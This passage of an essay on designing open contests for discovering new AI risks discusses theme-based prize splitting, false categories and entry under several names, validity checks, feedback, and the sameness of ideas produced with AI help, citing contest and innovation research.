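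A bigger prize can reduce variety in this model, because it gives specialists a reason to leave the subjects they know and move towards the middle. A pharmacist and an air-traffic controller might each write about their own work if the prize is $5,000, but if it is $500,000, both might study whatever subject they expect to win. An organiser may therefore get more variety by recruiting people from different trades than by offering a larger prize.

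The kind of reward also affects who enters. For *Cash or Non-Cash?*, Riedl, Füller and colleagues (2024) let more than 1,000 participants in a contest for a nonprofit cause choose from six rewards. Cash was the most popular reward, with 28%, but 49% chose a non-cash reward and 23% made no choice. In a separate randomised experiment, people who could choose between cash and a donation had better ideas than people who could not. Gig workers, who mainly wanted to earn money, had no interest in the non-cash rewards and did no better with a choice.

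Riedl and colleagues measured the quality of the ideas and the effort behind them, so their results don't show whether offering a choice of rewards makes ideas more varied. A choice might increase variety by attracting different people. A hospital pharmacist, for example, would have had little use for OpenAI's API credits.

### Sharing a prize within each theme

An organiser can also reserve money for each theme. Suppose a contest about risks to hospitals and ports sets aside $50,000 for each theme, split equally among everyone who submits a valid entry on it. If 70 people submit valid entries about hospitals and 30 about ports, each hospital entrant gets $714 and each port entrant gets $1,667.

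Someone who switches from hospitals to ports becomes the 31st entrant there and gets $1,613, more than twice as much as before. People gain by switching until each theme has 50 entrants and each entrant gets $1,000. If the organiser had put the $100,000 into one pot for all 100 people, everyone would have got $1,000 from the start and had no reason to switch.

Under equal sharing, a careless entry earns as much as a careful one. The organiser could instead give each theme's $50,000 to its best entry. If the entrants are equally able, their chances are 1 in 70 for hospitals and 1 in 30 for ports, so the average winnings are still $714 and $1,667. The less crowded theme remains more attractive, and entrants now have a reason to do good work.

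Entrants can respond to crowding only if they know roughly how crowded each theme is. The organiser could publish a running count of entries for each theme without revealing their content. This might backfire if late entrants all rushed to the less crowded themes, or assumed the crowded ones were what the organiser wanted.

A more basic problem is that these rules spread people across themes the organiser has already named. To find a missing risk category, the organiser would also have to set aside money for entries that fit none of those themes, and that money would attract cheats.

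### False categories and split identities

If the organiser promised another $50,000 for any new theme, the only entrant in a theme would take the whole sum, 70 times as much as a hospital entrant gets. People would have a strong reason to propose impossible or trivial themes, or to give an old theme a new name, such as "risks to hospitals at weekends".

If a false theme has a 2% chance of getting past the judges, it earns $1,000 on average, which is more than an honest entry about hospitals earns. The judges would have to catch about 98.6% of false themes to bring that average down to $714. Even then, a false theme takes little effort to write, so honest entrants might add a few to their real entries in case one wins.

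Shared prizes also reward people for entering under several names. A port entrant who enters again under a second name holds two of 31 shares and collects $3,226 instead of $1,667. If everybody does this, each person's share of the prize is the same as before, and the judges have twice as much to read.

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, examine such tricks in contests where people or AI agents keep improving a publicly scored solution. They applied one recent challenge's published prize schedule to the record of one of its tracks and found that the winner of one prize period would have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by splitting the same work between two names.

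When scores are exact, Zanolini and Le favour paying for the progress each step adds, at rates fixed in advance. At $100 a point, someone who adds ten points gets $1,000, whether they submit the work in one step or two, under one name or five. The nearest equivalent in a risk contest would be to pay a fixed sum once for each new category and nothing for repeats, so no one would gain by resubmitting an entry under a second name. But this is close to the first-reporter rule in bug bounties, which encourages haste, and a cheat could still split one category into two to be paid twice.

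Judges' scores are never exact, so a contest can also end up paying for useless ideas. Zanolini and Le prove that, for one common type of random error, any rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back will also pay something, on average, for a useless change. They also tested a simple acceptance check on their own training runs, and in 8 of 20 trials it passed a change that only renamed a variable.

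They suggest charging a fee for each submission that is at least as large as what an attempt earns by luck. In the invented contest, the fee would be $1,000, which few hobbyists would pay. A fee that high would defeat the purpose of an open call, and any fee conflicts with Terwiesch and Xu's conclusion that entry should be free.

The organiser would do better to spend the money on a good validity check, which has several jobs:

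- Judges reject entries with no plausible path to serious harm.
- Sorters decide which entries need their own test or safeguard without knowing who sent them or how much money depends on the answer.
- The organiser settles the categories after the deadline, so that entrants can't adjust their labels to fit.
- Winners prove who they are before they get paid, and each person can collect only one share of a theme's prize.

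Paying in stages would also make cheating less attractive, without an entry fee. If the organiser paid $2,000 for a new theme at first and the other $48,000 only after specialists had investigated it, a false theme with a 2% chance of passing the first check would earn an average of $40 at that stage. However, the organiser would have to pay for the investigations.

### Working alone and seeing other people's ideas

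Showing entrants the other entries could help them avoid repeating ideas, but it could also lead them to copy. The closest experimental evidence comes from groups thinking up new products. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members worked alone first and then met.

Groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time as groups that worked together from the start, and both their average idea and their best idea were better. The researchers collected about 20 quality ratings for each idea and asked about 40 consumers whether they would buy the product. Earlier research suggests that talking gets in the way because only one person can speak at a time, people fear criticism, and some leave the work to others.

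Girotra and colleagues also found that ideas that built on a previous idea were worse on average, although brainstorming guides often recommend this. That is a reason not to show entrants rival entries while they are still thinking. But reading a list of entries, unlike sitting in a meeting, doesn't stop anyone else from working. It can also show people which ideas are taken, which is why Linux's maintainers now want reporters to describe AI-found bugs on public lists.

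An organiser could get some of both benefits by running two rounds. Entrants would send their first ideas privately, and the organiser would then publish the themes and invite more entries on anything missing. The Inverse Scaling Prize had two rounds, but its organisers used the time between them to help people improve their existing entries.

A high score shows entrants what the judges like and encourages similar entries. At DEF CON in 2024, $50 payments for interesting single examples brought in many jailbreaks within a day. Privately telling an entrant only that an idea is already known should discourage repetition without steering everyone towards the ideas the judges prefer.

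The organiser must also decide whether to announce successes while the contest is still open. *Contests for Experimentation* models contests in which people learn as they go whether the innovation is possible. Giving the whole prize to one winner works best if the organiser announces success immediately. Under some conditions, though, the organiser can do better by hiding successes and sharing the prize equally among those who succeed.

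Most bug bounties hide reports and pay only the first person to report a flaw. That combination does poorly in this model, though the model leaves out the need to hide flaws from attackers. An organiser that has to keep entries secret for safety might consider splitting the prize among people who independently found the same danger. It would then need a strict identity check, because one person could enter under several names to collect more than one share.

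### When entrants use the same AI models

Two strangers can now submit the same idea because they asked the same AI model. Linux's maintainers have seen this happen with bug reports, and Bosse and colleagues have seen it with AI-written forecasting questions.

In both cases the AI did much of the searching. People who use a model to develop their own ideas may not end up with such similar ones. That probably depends a lot on whether they ask the model for the idea or only for help with the writing.

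AI could also change the kind of work entrants do. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) describe contestants who divide their time between creative work, which benefits from expertise, and mechanical work, such as trying many settings in a program. AI makes mechanical work more productive for everybody, and the organiser sees only the final performance. As AI improves, mechanical work crowds out creative work, until the organiser can no longer tell from the results who has expertise.

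Qiu and colleagues compared this model with nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle competitions. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones and about the same number of mechanical ones, which fits the model. But the competitions took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they can't show how AI assistance affects contestants. The study also measured effort, and creative effort doesn't guarantee that two people will have different ideas.

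They mainly recommend giving more weight to the creative part of the task and more of the prize money to the top performers. Concentrating the money this way could make ideas less varied, since Protopappas and Rietzke found that larger prizes can draw specialists towards the middle. An organiser could reduce this conflict by tying the largest rewards to how much an entry differs from the others, as the bonus tournament does indirectly.

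Besides publishing the models' common answers in advance as known ideas, an organiser has two plausible ways to make AI-assisted entries less alike, though the evidence for both is indirect:

- Entrants could write down their own idea before consulting a model. This follows the order that worked for Girotra and colleagues' groups, with the model in place of the meeting.
- The organiser could give each entrant a different document to start from, such as an accident report from an unfamiliar industry, much as Bosse and colleagues gave their agents different articles.

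An organiser could cheaply test the different starting documents before opening a contest. It would ask a model for 200 risks with no document and another 200 with a different accident report each time. Sorters who didn't know which risks came from the reports would group all 400 by the safeguard each one needs. If the reports didn't increase the number of categories, they would probably be little help to entrants who rely on the model. If the number did increase, the sorters would still have to check that the extra categories were plausible.

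### Choosing the rules

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of any of the table's choices in a public contest for new risks. The last column shows which rules organisers have used without comparing them with an alternative, and which rules nobody appears to have tried.

| Design choice | Likely effect on novelty | Main cost | Strength of evidence | Use in risk contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
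| Prompt: ask a broad question and give no examples | Fewer repeats | More entries that miss the point | Moderate: the narrowest brief in Kornish and Ulrich's data had the most repetition, but they did not vary the examples | DARPA used it; never tested |
| Known-ideas list: publish it and pay nothing for matches | Fewer entries that repeat the list | The list may reveal dangerous ideas or limit people's thinking | Weak: DEF CON's 2023 handout had no comparison group | Used for one task; never tested |
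| Prize split: reserve money for each theme and pay a bonus for being different | Entrants spread out | Rewards false categories and, where people share a prize, split identities | Theory only: Letina and Schmutzler support the bonus | Never tried |
| Duplicate rule: pay once for each new category | Less reason to send an obvious idea | People rush, and honest latecomers get nothing | Theory only, for contests with exact scores: Zanolini and Le | Bug bounties pay once per flaw; never tested for categories |
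| Feedback: tell people privately that an idea is known, without scoring it | Entrants move on to other ideas | Judges must read entries while the contest is open | Weak and indirect: Girotra and colleagues found that building on earlier ideas did not help | Never tried in this form |
| Evidence required: accept a short abstract, then fund a test | Lets in ideas that nobody can demonstrate yet | More weak entries, and money for the tests | Weak: DARPA published no results from Improv | DARPA used it; never tested |
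| Entrant mix: recruit people from different trades | More unfamiliar ideas | Recruitment, and judges from more fields | Moderate: Franke and colleagues' experiment on safety gear, and theory from Protopappas and Rietzke | DARPA sought a mix; never tested |
| Judging: use many judges and score novelty separately | Unfamiliar entries are more likely to survive | Experts' time, and more false alarms | Mixed: Harvard's data show how much a small panel depends on luck, but only weakly support a bias against novelty | OpenAI scored novelty separately in 2025; never tested |
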